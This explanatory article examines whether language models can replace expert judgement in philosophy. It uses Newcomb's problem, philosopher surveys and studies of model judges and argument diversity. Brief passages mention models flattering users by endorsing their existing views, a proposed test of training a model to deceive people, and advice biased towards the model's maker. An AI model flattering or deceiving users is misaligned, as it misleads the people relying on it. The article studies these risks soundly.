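# Whether language models can stand in for human expert judgement in philosophy and other expert fields

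## What it means for a model to stand in for an expert

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and researchers and institutions increasingly ask them questions they once asked doctors, lawyers, forecasters and philosophers. A model becomes a *stand-in* when someone uses its output where they would otherwise have sought an expert's judgement. Whether that is sensible depends on the field and on what the person wanted from the expert. Philosophy is a difficult case because we can rarely check whether a philosopher's answer was right.

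Developers train the models in two main stages. During pre-training, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the model gets the opening of a document (a book, a news article, a forum thread) and learns to predict what comes next. To do this well, it has to learn facts about the world and how particular people write and argue. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama, for example, requires some model of Barack Obama. Post-training then adjusts the model to give the sort of replies the developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways of doing this with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that fit human preferences and penalise those that don't. For maths and code, they can use "verifiable rewards", which depend on whether the answer is correct. Philosophical questions such as whether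 we have free will have no agreed answers to check against, so in philosophy developers mostly have to rely on preferences.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone, or both. Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. The player knows all this. The physicist William Newcomb came up with the puzzle, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

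| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both pays $1,000 more either way. If *p* is the chance that the million is there, taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, whatever *p* is.

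The argument for taking one box starts from the predictor's accuracy. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. A player who takes one box can then expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while a player who takes both can expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance.

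Both sides accept both calculations but disagree about which probabilities a rational person should use. One-boxers use the probability of the million *given* the choice. Two-boxers object that the choice is only evidence about what is in the box and has no effect on it. Nozick's illustration, which Schmidtz and Wright retell, concerns Joe, whose father is either Stu or Tom. Stu had an inheritable disease linked to a genetic leaning towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but choosing an athletic career would be evidence that Tom is his father and that he did not inherit the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father is.

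One-boxers reply that they end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of two-boxing answer that the game is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would prepare for the game by cultivating a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational.

### Three jobs

Someone who asks a chatbot, rather than a decision theorist, about Newcomb's problem may want to know what philosophers think about it, to get an essay on it marked, or to decide how many boxes to take. People describe all three uses as "replacing the expert", but a model can be good at one and very bad at another.

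Predicting what experts would say is the least ambitious way for a model to stand in for them, and for Newcomb's problem a tester can compare the prediction with survey results. In October and November 2020 the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take part online. They were regular faculty at philosophy departments in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, plus philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 per cent) finished. The survey had 100 questions, nearly all multiple choice. Everybody got 40 of them, and each respondent also got at least ten of the other 60, chosen at random. Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it. They could also judge each option separately (and so back more than one), write in an alternative, or say that they did not know the issue well enough. The published percentages combine those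 who accepted an answer with those who leaned towards it, and leave out anyone who skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough. The survey included no questions from non-Western or non-analytic traditions, so its results cover a narrower range of philosophy than the phrase "what philosophers think" suggests.

On Newcomb's problem, 39.0 per cent favoured taking both boxes, 31.2 per cent favoured one, and 30.2 per cent gave some other answer. Those figures come from only about 1,070 people, as the other four in ten respondents skipped the question or did not feel they knew it. On ethical theory, 37.0 per cent favoured virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32.1 per cent favoured deontology (which starts from duties), and 30.6 per cent favoured consequentialism (which looks only at outcomes). There was more agreement about the external world, with 79.5 per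 cent accepting or leaning towards non-sceptical realism, roughly the view that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it.

A model predicts well if it comes close to such numbers, whether a researcher asks for percentages directly or builds a silicon sample, a set of survey answers from a model told to answer as particular people. But the survey results are public, and a model may have memorised them in pre-training without being able to tell a good argument about Newcomb's problem from a bad one. An accurate prediction also doesn't settle which answer is right. Two-boxers lead by eight points but fall well short of a majority, and specialists in decision theory answer differently from philosophers in general. The survey's organisers declined to offer their results as a guide to the truth because they thought it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

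Conversely, a model can give the most common expert answer and still misrepresent how experts are divided. A model that replies "take both boxes" every time agrees with the largest group of philosophers. But if its replies are treated as a sample of the profession, they overstate support for two-boxing by 61 percentage points.

Rating arguments is a different skill. Suppose an essay argues that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up richer and that one-boxing is therefore rational, and a critic responds that the game rewards irrationality. A rater has to judge how good that response is. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) gathered expert ratings of critiques like this, including how central the point under attack is and how successfully the critique attacks it. They hold that people disagree less when evaluating arguments than when evaluating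 conclusions. Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. We don't know whether it is true. But if Alice defends it only for finite cases and Bob objects that it struggles with infinite amounts of good, a utilitarian and an anti-utilitarian can both see that his objection doesn't address her claim.

Newcomb's problem seems to work the same way. A committed one-boxer can recognise "the boxes are already full" as a serious point, and both camps can see why "no such predictor exists" is a weak one, since decision theory is supposed to cover possible cases as well as realistic ones. Cooper and colleagues concede that their thesis is hard to justify in theory. They offer instead the observation that few of the big philosophical debates have been settled, yet both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks teach those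 arguments.

A model judge, meaning a language model that rates or grades texts, can still disagree with the experts. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models repeatedly propose counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts and then repair the definitions. Both human experts and a model judge rejected many of the counterexamples, but the model judge accepted roughly twice as many as the experts did. Its judgements of individual counterexamples were still moderately consistent with theirs. Given these results, one might use the model to rank counterexamples by how promising they are, but should not use it to count how many succeed.

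Two philosophers can give an essay on Newcomb's problem the same mark and still disagree about whether to take one box or both, because they weigh the same good arguments differently. A model that reproduced their marks exactly would have learned nothing about how to weigh those arguments, so its marks would not settle how many boxes to take.

Giving a verdict that people rely on is therefore the most demanding job, and the right verdict can depend on the circumstances of the person asking. People face real decisions with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Schmidtz and Wright discuss the hypothesis that smoking does not cause cancer and that one gene causes both. If that were true, smoking would be like taking the second box, since it would add pleasure without changing the risk of cancer, and someone who enjoyed it might as well smoke. If smoking does cause cancer, the same reasoning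 is disastrous. A person who doesn't know which is true has good reason not to smoke. Similarly, Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they were sure that their choice had no influence on the contents, but only one if they could not rule it out. So a model could give the most popular answer to the textbook puzzle and still do harm if the user applied that answer to a case where the causes are uncertain, and the model didn't point out the difference and the user didn't notice it.

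### Checkable and contested questions

A *checkable question* is one whose answer a proof, an experiment or later events can verify. A *contested question* has no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for settling it. Cooper and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They call the second kind "conceptual questions", give ethics, free will and consciousness as examples, and add that people can make progress on them by considering and debating arguments. They contrast these with questions such as whether a given chemical can cause cancer and whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true.

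The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since shown how much the distinction matters. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that came out of work with the company's model, Claude. A computer could check every step, so it made no difference whether Claude's judgement resembles a number theorist's. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checking software and its library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

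No test like this exists for a contested question. The tester instead has to compare the model with a *reference panel*, a group of experts whose judgements serve as the standard. This can establish that the model agrees with the panel, but not that either is right, because they could share a mistake. Low agreement could mean that the model is worse than the panel or, at least in principle, better, and the score would be the same either way. When the panel itself splits 39 to 31 per cent, with the other 30 per cent taking neither side, it isn't even obvious which experts the model should agree with.

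Many questions combine a part that can be calculated or proved with a part that is contested. In Newcomb's problem, given a 90 per cent predictor and a stated way of assigning probabilities, one can calculate which choice has the higher expected payoff, but whether a rational player should assign probabilities that way is contested. Cooper and colleagues find the same combination in the theory of voting, where one can prove that a set of axioms is inconsistent but not which properties a voting rule ought to have. An exam that scores both parts together will overstate the judgement of a model that is strong on the proofs.

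Whether a tester can check a model's answer depends as much on the model's task as on the subject. Philosophers dispute whether taking both boxes is rational, but a tester can check the claim that most philosophers in the survey favoured taking both boxes, which is false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) points out that everyone can agree that a statement like "this person said that torture is wrong" is true or false, whatever they think about the status of moral claims. Predictions of expert opinion can therefore be checked even in philosophy. When a model gives ratings, a tester can check whether they match the panel's, but not whether the panel marked well. There is no direct way to check a model's verdict on a contested question.

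### Scarce experts

The obvious alternative is to keep asking experts, but it is hard to get enough of them. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, when they tried to assess the evidence that AI systems are conscious. Their statistical method starts with 13 perspectives on what consciousness is, identifies which features of a system count as evidence under each perspective, and breaks those features down into 206 indicators, such as whether the system maintains an internal model of itself. Experts then estimate the probability that a given system has each indicator.

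Shiller and colleagues had 16 expert surveys on language models, only six of which covered every indicator, and two on chickens. They filled in the answers for humans and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA themselves. To weight the 13 perspectives by plausibility, they approached around 30 experts and got ratings from 13. They call collecting expert data "a significant bottleneck". Collecting it will not get easier, because the language models in the study date from around 2024 and the team wants to extend the method to reasoning models, AI agents, insects and other systems, some of which few experts know well.

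A language model could assess each new system on all 206 indicators on the day of its release. Some indicators, such as whether a system is carbon-based, can be checked without an expert. Others depend on theory, as Shiller and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot has consistent preferences, for example, depends partly on what one thinks a preference is, and an expert's answer may be influenced by views about machine consciousness that the survey was supposed to keep out. A language model standing in for the expert could have leanings of its own, and it would be judging language models.

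The final result would not expose the error either. Modellers usually test a statistical model on data they have held back, but no one ever observes conclusively whether another system is conscious. Shiller and colleagues had to rely on indirect checks, mainly whether the results for familiar cases were sensible. With the perspectives weighted by plausibility, the median probability of consciousness was 0.85 for humans, 0.49 for chickens and 0.006 for ELIZA, which is at least the right order. For the 2024 language models it was 0.08. The team warns against reading this as an 8 per cent chance, since the figure depends heavily on a starting probability of one in six that they chose for illustration. They put more trust in the comparisons between systems and in whether the evidence raised or lowered each estimate. Those depend on the indicator ratings, so a stand-in that was too generous about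 preferences or self-models could raise the estimate for language models while the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA still looked sensible.

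## How a model's answers may mirror, amplify or distort expert reasoning

Developers don't program expert judgement into a language model by hand, so anyone who uses one in place of an expert needs a reason to think it has learned that judgement. Several reasons are possible, and they support different uses.

### Learning from what experts write

The simplest reason a model's answers may mirror expert reasoning is that its training data includes experts' written conclusions and arguments. A model that has learned to continue such writing well has probably picked up some of the judgement behind it.

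In the BrainBench test, test-takers choose which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract reports the study's real result. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent and human experts 63.4 per cent. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) asked whether doing well on the test required general reasoning ability or only the patterns in the field's literature. They trained a very small model on 1.3 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of neuroscience text, and it did about as well as the experts.

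A model can even outperform everyone it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than any player in the data. They explain that when a model's temperature setting is low, it nearly always picks the most likely continuation, which works like a majority vote among the people in the training data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with invented facts and 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and made errors independently of the others, yet the model got over 80 per cent of queries right. About 20 experts knew each fact, which is enough for the correct answer to get the most votes when the others' wrong answers are scattered.

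Real people often share misconceptions, and then a majority vote won't help. A model can still benefit if people write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, an average of 60 per cent. If each writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, a model that reproduces the mixture is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent of the time. If both write equally about everything, it is right only 60 per cent of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove the general condition for such a benefit with two experts *a* and *b*: averaged over questions, (*a*'s accuracy − *b*'s accuracy) × (*a*'s share of the text − *b*'s share) must be positive.

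They also describe how a model can combine knowledge that no single expert has. The Leiter Reports blog post *Philosopher Daniel Greco is training AI systems to replace him* (2026) gives a possible example. Greco, whom AI companies pay to test their models, asked one whether a certain functionalist theory of mind fits with the argument that God designed the world. Philosophers seldom discuss the two together, and he thought the answer was better than he would expect from his graduate students. This is one philosopher's impression, and a commenter who used a free version of Claude found that its first answers seemed reasonable but did not withstand questioning.

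Philosophy may not meet the conditions that make inheritance work in neuroscience. Many people without training write about God, free will and right and wrong, whereas few write about cryptography. A prompt that reads like the opening of a journal article should produce a more expert continuation, but experts also disagree among themselves, and their disagreement isn't random error. At low temperature, which removes blunders in chess, a model that had learned philosophers' exact split on Newcomb's problem would recommend taking both boxes every time and omit the one-boxers' view.

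Philosophers' publications are also not a sample of their beliefs. Plakias argues in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* that no norm requires philosophers to believe their own papers. Buckwalter thinks, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, that research is better off with such a norm. Plakias grants that most authors probably believe what they publish, so insincerity is likely a small part of the problem. But she also discusses advocacy bias, in which people tasked with defending a view become more convinced of it and worse at spotting its flaws. And Barnett recommends in *Philosophy Without Belief* that philosophers arrive at their views by "insulated" reasoning, which sets aside worries such as other philosophers' disagreement. A paper written this way may sound more confident than its author would be if asked how likely its conclusion is to be true.

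Who writes the training text probably affects how well a model's answers reflect expert opinion. Many respondents to the PhilPapers survey gave no view on Newcomb's problem, and people without a view rarely publish papers about it. Someone with twenty papers on decision theory also contributes far more text than someone with one.

These problems do less damage to what a model learns about arguments. Plakias notes that reviewers read papers without knowing who wrote them because they want the author's evidence. She would stand by a favourable review even if the author turned out to have just published the opposite view. The quality of an argument in the training data doesn't depend on whether anybody believed it. So inheritance gives a better reason to trust a model's ratings of arguments than to trust its estimates of what philosophers think. It gives even less reason to trust the model's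 verdicts, since the most common answer in the literature may be wrong.

### What feedback training does to the answers

Post-training may undo some of what a model inherits from pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to the same prompt and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the textbook version, each reply's ideal probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to one.

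Modest preferences can therefore have large effects. Suppose a model originally gives one familiar argument 40 per cent of the time and six rarer ones 10 per cent each. If the familiar argument's higher reward multiplies its probability by five relative to the others, its share rises to 2.0 ÷ 2.6, or 77 per cent, and each rare argument drops below 4 per cent. The same mechanism can favour agreement. If raters like replies that endorse the opinion in their question, the same model may give both one-boxers and two-boxers answers that support their existing view.

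The best recent evidence on narrowing comes from Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times*, and had five models from different companies answer the same questions. For each debate, they compared the human writers' main arguments with one another, then compared one representative argument from each model in the same way. They found that 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within the debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene and dropping the neurotic pursuit of sterility, but only two of the nine human writers did. Others wrote about religious purification, or about advertisers who exploit social anxiety.

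Part of the gap probably arises because the newspaper invited the human writers. Editors tend to look for people who will say different things, so an ordinary group of experts might repeat one another more. The essays also came from public debates rather than philosophy seminars, although researchers have measured a similar loss of variety in simulated philosophers.

Asking models for variety helps up to a point. When Kim and colleagues told the models to vary their arguments as widely as possible, between 45 and 82 per cent of the arguments were unique, depending on the model. Yet each model produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five together found 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8 per cent of those that only one person had made. This is a serious gap in a stand-in, because people often consult a specialist to hear an objection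 that nobody else would think of.

Kim and colleagues suggest feedback training as one possible cause of the narrowing, and another of their results is consistent with this. They gave pairs of essays to two reward models that developers had trained on human preferences. When the essays were by people, the reward models favoured common arguments over unique ones in 75 and 67 per cent of debates. Four other automatic evaluators, including model judges, also tended to favour common arguments. Feedback training can therefore reward common arguments, but showing that it caused the narrowing would require comparing the same models before and after that training. This study compared finished models with people.

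A narrow range of arguments isn't always a fault. If one argument is the best, good judges should converge on it, and Kim and colleagues measured variety rather than quality. But a user who sees the same argument from every model can't tell whether the models give it because it is the best or because raters were comfortable with it.

For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American departments, who described the models of the time as "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". They found the models too neutral and detached to take a position, and too servile to challenge the user's. These are opinions about models of the GPT-4 generation, and the interviews did not measure how often a model gave way to a user. But the weakness the philosophers described would matter a great deal to anyone trying out an argument.

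### Philosophers as graders

If the problem is the preferences of ordinary raters, philosophers could rate the answers instead. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade models on how well they reason, whatever conclusion they reach, and developers train the models towards higher grades. In time this should produce models somewhat better at philosophy than their graders. Those models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

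The plan works only if people and models can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The post gives the example that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to write at his level. A reader at Forethought, the research organisation that published the post, found the general premise far from obvious. In mathematics the reason for the gap is clear, since one can check a proof line by line without knowing how to find it. But a philosophical argument can be valid at every step and still rest on a premise that fails because of an objection nobody has thought of. To judge the argument well, a grader has to look for such objections, which is a large part of doing philosophy.

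Greco's experience suggests that having experts grade models is already getting expensive. He reports that finding a mistake in a leading model now takes hours of paid expert labour and typically a misleading prompt. That could mean that few mistakes remain or that they have become too subtle for the graders, and the grades alone don't show which. The model judge in Drucker and Mahowald's study was more lenient than the experts, and Kim and colleagues' model judges preferred common arguments. If models grade later generations of models, such leanings could pass from each generation to the next.

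As a safeguard, Bentham's Bulldog proposes using several models as graders and trusting the conclusions they converge on. The post compares philosophy to biology, where a sufficiently competent person can see that the theory of evolution is true. It also admits that the comparison may fail, because the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, higher grades would not bring the two together, and the method would produce excellent, useful critics of arguments but do little to settle contested questions. Developers could test the main premise on people before relying on it, for instance by checking whether graduate students grade professional work the same way professionals do.

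### Shulman's proposal

To avoid relying on anyone's taste in philosophy, the researcher Carl Shulman proposed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers find out which ways of reasoning work on checkable questions and then use them on contested ones. They would write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language, have models follow them on questions with known answers, and see which rules lead to correct answers. They would keep the set of rules small and simple so that nobody could build their preferred conclusions into it. They would also test the rules by training a model to deceive people while obeying them. They would finish these tests before turning to questions such as what is good.

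One of Shulman's precedents is the Registered Report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. By his account, only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, while registered ones replicate roughly as often as they should. The rule made a large difference without specifying what any particular study should find.

Answers to contested questions depend on starting intuitions as well as on reasoning. Two models that follow the same rules, calculate flawlessly and forecast elections equally well will still disagree about Newcomb's problem if one starts from the intuition that a rational choice depends only on what it causes and the other from the intuition that rational players should end up rich. Checkable questions won't show which model is right, because both predict the same payoffs.

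Bentham's Bulldog considers Shulman's plan arguably the most promising one, but concedes that good moral reasoning may not be enough without the right intuitions. Carlsmith raises a deeper version of this worry in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Forecasters can practise on short-range questions or past events, but ethics never provides empirical feedback of that kind. He also suspects that the way humans extend their moral concepts to new cases is partly peculiar to humans, and that not all rational beings would arrive at it. If so, a model's success in physics is weak evidence that it will reason well about ethics. That success might even be misleading, because discounting intuition in favour of data and simple theories often works in science, and a model that learned this too well might discount the intuition that pointless suffering is bad.

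Shulman's partial answer is that contested questions often include claims that can be checked. People once argued that women should be barred from certain professions because they did not want to enter them, but if that were true, a bar would have been pointless. Better reasoning about facts and logic would have removed that argument without settling any deep question in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog adds that some intuitions come from known biases, such as our failure to register how large a problem is, and that a model might not share them.

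In the comments at Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that researchers should also test the models on philosophical cases where we are already confident of the answer. The reader who had raised the difficulty still objected that choosing which answers count as correct already requires a philosophical method. Suitable tests are also scarce. Shulman would like to know whether a model given only the data available in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics, but he points out that big discoveries are few and connected, so correcting a model on quantum mechanics also reveals something about nuclear weapons.

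The proposal could therefore remove factual and logical mistakes from a philosophical debate and show which conclusions follow from which starting points. But it provides no way to choose between starting points that do equally well on every checkable question.

### Agreement between models

Perhaps the choice could be based on agreement. Bentham's Bulldog would look for agreement between models, and between methods as different as the ladder and Shulman's plan, because inquirers who are tracking the truth should reach the same conclusions. Shulman makes a similar point about factual disputes. Scientists from religions with incompatible creation stories agree on when the dinosaurs lived. He expects that if rival political parties each trained an AI system to predict accurately, the systems would agree too, and that the public could take this as a sign of reliability.

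The scientists' agreement is impressive because their upbringings inclined them towards different views. Language models, by contrast, learn from much of the same text, and their developers adjust them in similar ways. Kim and colleagues' models came from five companies but gave one answer about cleanliness where human writers gave several. The models' memory of old debates does not fully explain this similarity. In six recent *Boston Review* forums, which took place after the training data ended for three of the five models, 84.0 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models'.

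Agreement among models supports an answer only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree on it if it were wrong, so five models that share their errors may provide little more evidence than one. Agreement is stronger evidence when it would not have been predicted from the training text. Shared data would be a poor explanation if models from different developers, using different methods, all rejected something that most of the literature takes for granted, but it is the first explanation to consider when they all give the most popular answer to an old puzzle.

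### Simulated experts as scientific models

A silicon sample of philosophers should reproduce philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem, whether or not those views are correct. Using it as evidence of what philosophers think still needs a justification. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, treats simulated people as scientific models, which we study to learn about something else. A scale model represents a bridge because it resembles the bridge in the relevant respects. It is less clear why we should be able to learn about real philosophers from simulated ones.

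One possible justification for relying on a language model to simulate philosophers is that something inside the model corresponds to the way philosophers think. This is hard to establish, because even specialists don't know in detail what a trained network has learned. Another is that the simulation has a good record of predicting what people say, in which case one may rely on it without knowing how it works.

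A model's track record isn't enough on its own, because a model can get correct results by a bad method, such as memorising the PhilPapers results. Testers can partly address this by using unpublished answers. They can also look beyond single answers. Flórez Sánchez distinguishes *correspondence* with human behaviour from *consistency*, which includes whether a simulated person sticks to an identity and fits the profile. For example, a simulated philosopher who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the choice can't change their contents should also tell Nozick's Joe to become an academic.

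How much justification a simulation needs depends on its use. A good record on survey questions supports using it for similar questions. Using it to predict how philosophers would react to a new argument requires evidence that the simulated opinions change for the same reasons as real ones, and matching survey percentages don't provide that evidence. Flórez Sánchez thinks simulations can be valuable for exploration but need other methods alongside them.

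### Testimony and understanding

People who ask an expert for a verdict usually want to rely on it without redoing the work. In a philosophy master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) reviews theories of when this is reasonable. According to one theory, a hearer should assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent. DuVall concludes that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not as an ordinary testifier whose word is enough to justify a belief.

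We can test a model's competence, but it is harder to say what its sincerity would consist in, or what it would stand to lose by being wrong. A doctor, by contrast, can lose her licence for knowingly giving bad advice. Shulman mentions a practical version of the problem, in which ChatGPT recommends a regulation that happens to favour the company that made it, and a user therefore has reason to doubt the advice.

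One reply is that we trust thermometers because somebody has checked their readings, not because they are sincere. This supports relying on a model only for questions whose answers can be checked. On contested questions, the model is neither a sincere witness nor a tested instrument. But human testimony is also weak evidence in philosophy. Plakias denies that a famous philosopher's belief in a claim is itself good evidence for it, and expects authors to provide the evidence directly. If she is right, it matters little that a model can't testify when it offers an argument, and a reader who wants only a verdict shouldn't take one on trust from a model or a professor.

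Some philosophers think collecting verdicts misses the point of philosophy. Dan Kaufman argued this in August 2026 in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, responding to colleagues who compared philosophy to curing cancer, where nobody would care how the cure was found. Kaufman argued that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia and that the discipline will never settle on a "pile of truths". He thinks philosophy is closer to literature than to science, so it matters who has an idea and how they express it. He added that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which AI software lacks.

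David Wallace replied that philosophy's record of endless disagreement is a selection effect. Whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question, and people stopped counting it as philosophy once they had answered it. Wallace also asked what makes a work such as *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will, valuable. If its value lies in how Dennett came to write it, AI can't do philosophy. If its value lies in what it did for its readers, AI can do philosophy if it can produce texts that good. Wallace thought it definitely couldn't yet, and guessed that it wouldn't any time soon.

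Another commenter, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, suggested that philosophy accumulates results even if philosophers never agree on what is true. On this view, we know which objections each theory of mind faces and which versions of it fail, and AI should be very good at adding to that knowledge. Noichl's *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* had tried something similar in 2024. It used language models to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, along with whether each author was for or against them, and plotted the papers so that opposing camps on the same topic appeared side by side. Noichl doubted that the models of the time could produce interesting philosophy of their own, but mapping existing positions doesn't require that.

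A map is useful only to someone who can read it, and Kaufman's critics say less about this. DuVall argues that a model can help an individual understand something but cannot contribute to a group's understanding, because it doesn't grasp anything itself or recognise its dependence on the other members. Similarly, the philosophers whom Ye and colleagues interviewed valued conversation because other people made them explain and justify ideas they had taken for granted. Mitchell-Yellin, a commenter at Leiter Reports, distinguished a piece of philosophy's value to its author from its value to its readers, since an author can lose something by handing over the work even if the readers lose nothing.

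How much this matters depends on why someone is asking. A student who copies a model's answer to Newcomb's problem has wasted the exercise, even if the answer is right. A hospital ethics committee with a patient waiting does need a verdict, but its members also need to understand the reasons because they will have to explain the decision to the family.

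## Choosing the experts and measuring how far they agree

How closely a model agrees with philosophers can depend on which philosophers are chosen. On Newcomb's problem, 39 per cent of all philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey favoured taking two boxes and 31 per cent favoured taking one. The blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of the 48 decision theorists among them, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one. A model that always recommends two boxes would therefore agree with 39 per cent of the whole group but 73 per cent of the decision theorists. A model that exactly matched the whole group's split would understate decision theorists' support for two boxes by 34 percentage points.

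With only 48 people, the margin of error on their 73 per cent is about 13 points either way, which still leaves a clear gap between them and the profession as a whole. We can learn very little from smaller groups. In leading departments, specialists in Greek and Roman philosophy favoured one box by 41 per cent to 29, but there were only 17 of them, so the split was seven people to five.

### Specialists or the whole profession

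Specialists are worth asking because they know the arguments best, but they may have chosen their specialism because of what they already thought. Among those who favoured either theism or atheism in the 2020 survey, 78 per cent of philosophers of religion favoured theism, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Study may have convinced some of them, but many presumably took up the subject because they already believed in God.

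Something similar could be true of decision theory. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* compares groups from the 2009 PhilPapers survey. Among philosophy undergraduates, 18 per cent took one box, 16 per cent took both, and most of the rest had no view. Among faculty, 21 per cent took one box and 31 per cent took both. Perhaps people come to favour two-boxing as they learn more, or perhaps students who find it persuasive are more likely to become professors. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't separate the two explanations. The 2020 survey has the same limitation for specialists in general, and its data don't show whether specialist opinion is closer to the truth.

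The right panel of experts depends on what the model will be used for. If a user wants to know what philosophers think, the panel should be a broad sample of philosophers. If a model is to mark essays on decision theory, the panel should know the literature and include both one-boxers and two-boxers on Newcomb's problem. If the user wants to know which view is correct, a majority on either panel doesn't settle the question. The tester should name the panel before seeing the model's answers, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons to prefer experts who agree with the model.

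The tester must also decide what to do with people who skip a question or don't know it well enough to answer. On Newcomb's problem, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists 714 such people, and counting them would lower the two-boxers' share from 39 to 23 per cent. If they belong on the panel, a model that always picks a side misrepresents at least two philosophers in five.

### How stable are philosophers' judgements?

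A panel makes a poor standard if its members' answers would change for no good reason. The best evidence that philosophers' answers sometimes do comes from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. A philosopher's judgement about whether the two acts are equally bad shouldn't depend on which version they read first.

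Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed such cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. Among philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two acts the same when switching came first, and 73 per cent did when pushing came first. Among non-academics, the shares were 53 and 68 per cent. People who have just condemned pushing seem to feel some pressure to condemn switching too, while approving of switching seems to do much less to make pushing look acceptable.

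Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second experiment to look for conditions that would shrink the effect (*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated switching and one other act, either pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor, on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. This half took about twice as long as the rest.

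Across all participants, 24 per cent rated pushing and switching the same when switching came first, and 45 per cent did when pushing came first. This order effect was about as large for philosophers as for everyone else, and about as large with reflection as without. Philosophers who reported a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no more resistant to it. Putting pushing first raised the share who rated their two cases the same from 26 to 56 per cent among professors specialising in ethics, and from 42 to 52 per cent among the other philosophers. That comparison included only 99 ethicists, so it isn't good evidence that they are more affected by order, but it gives no sign that they are less affected.

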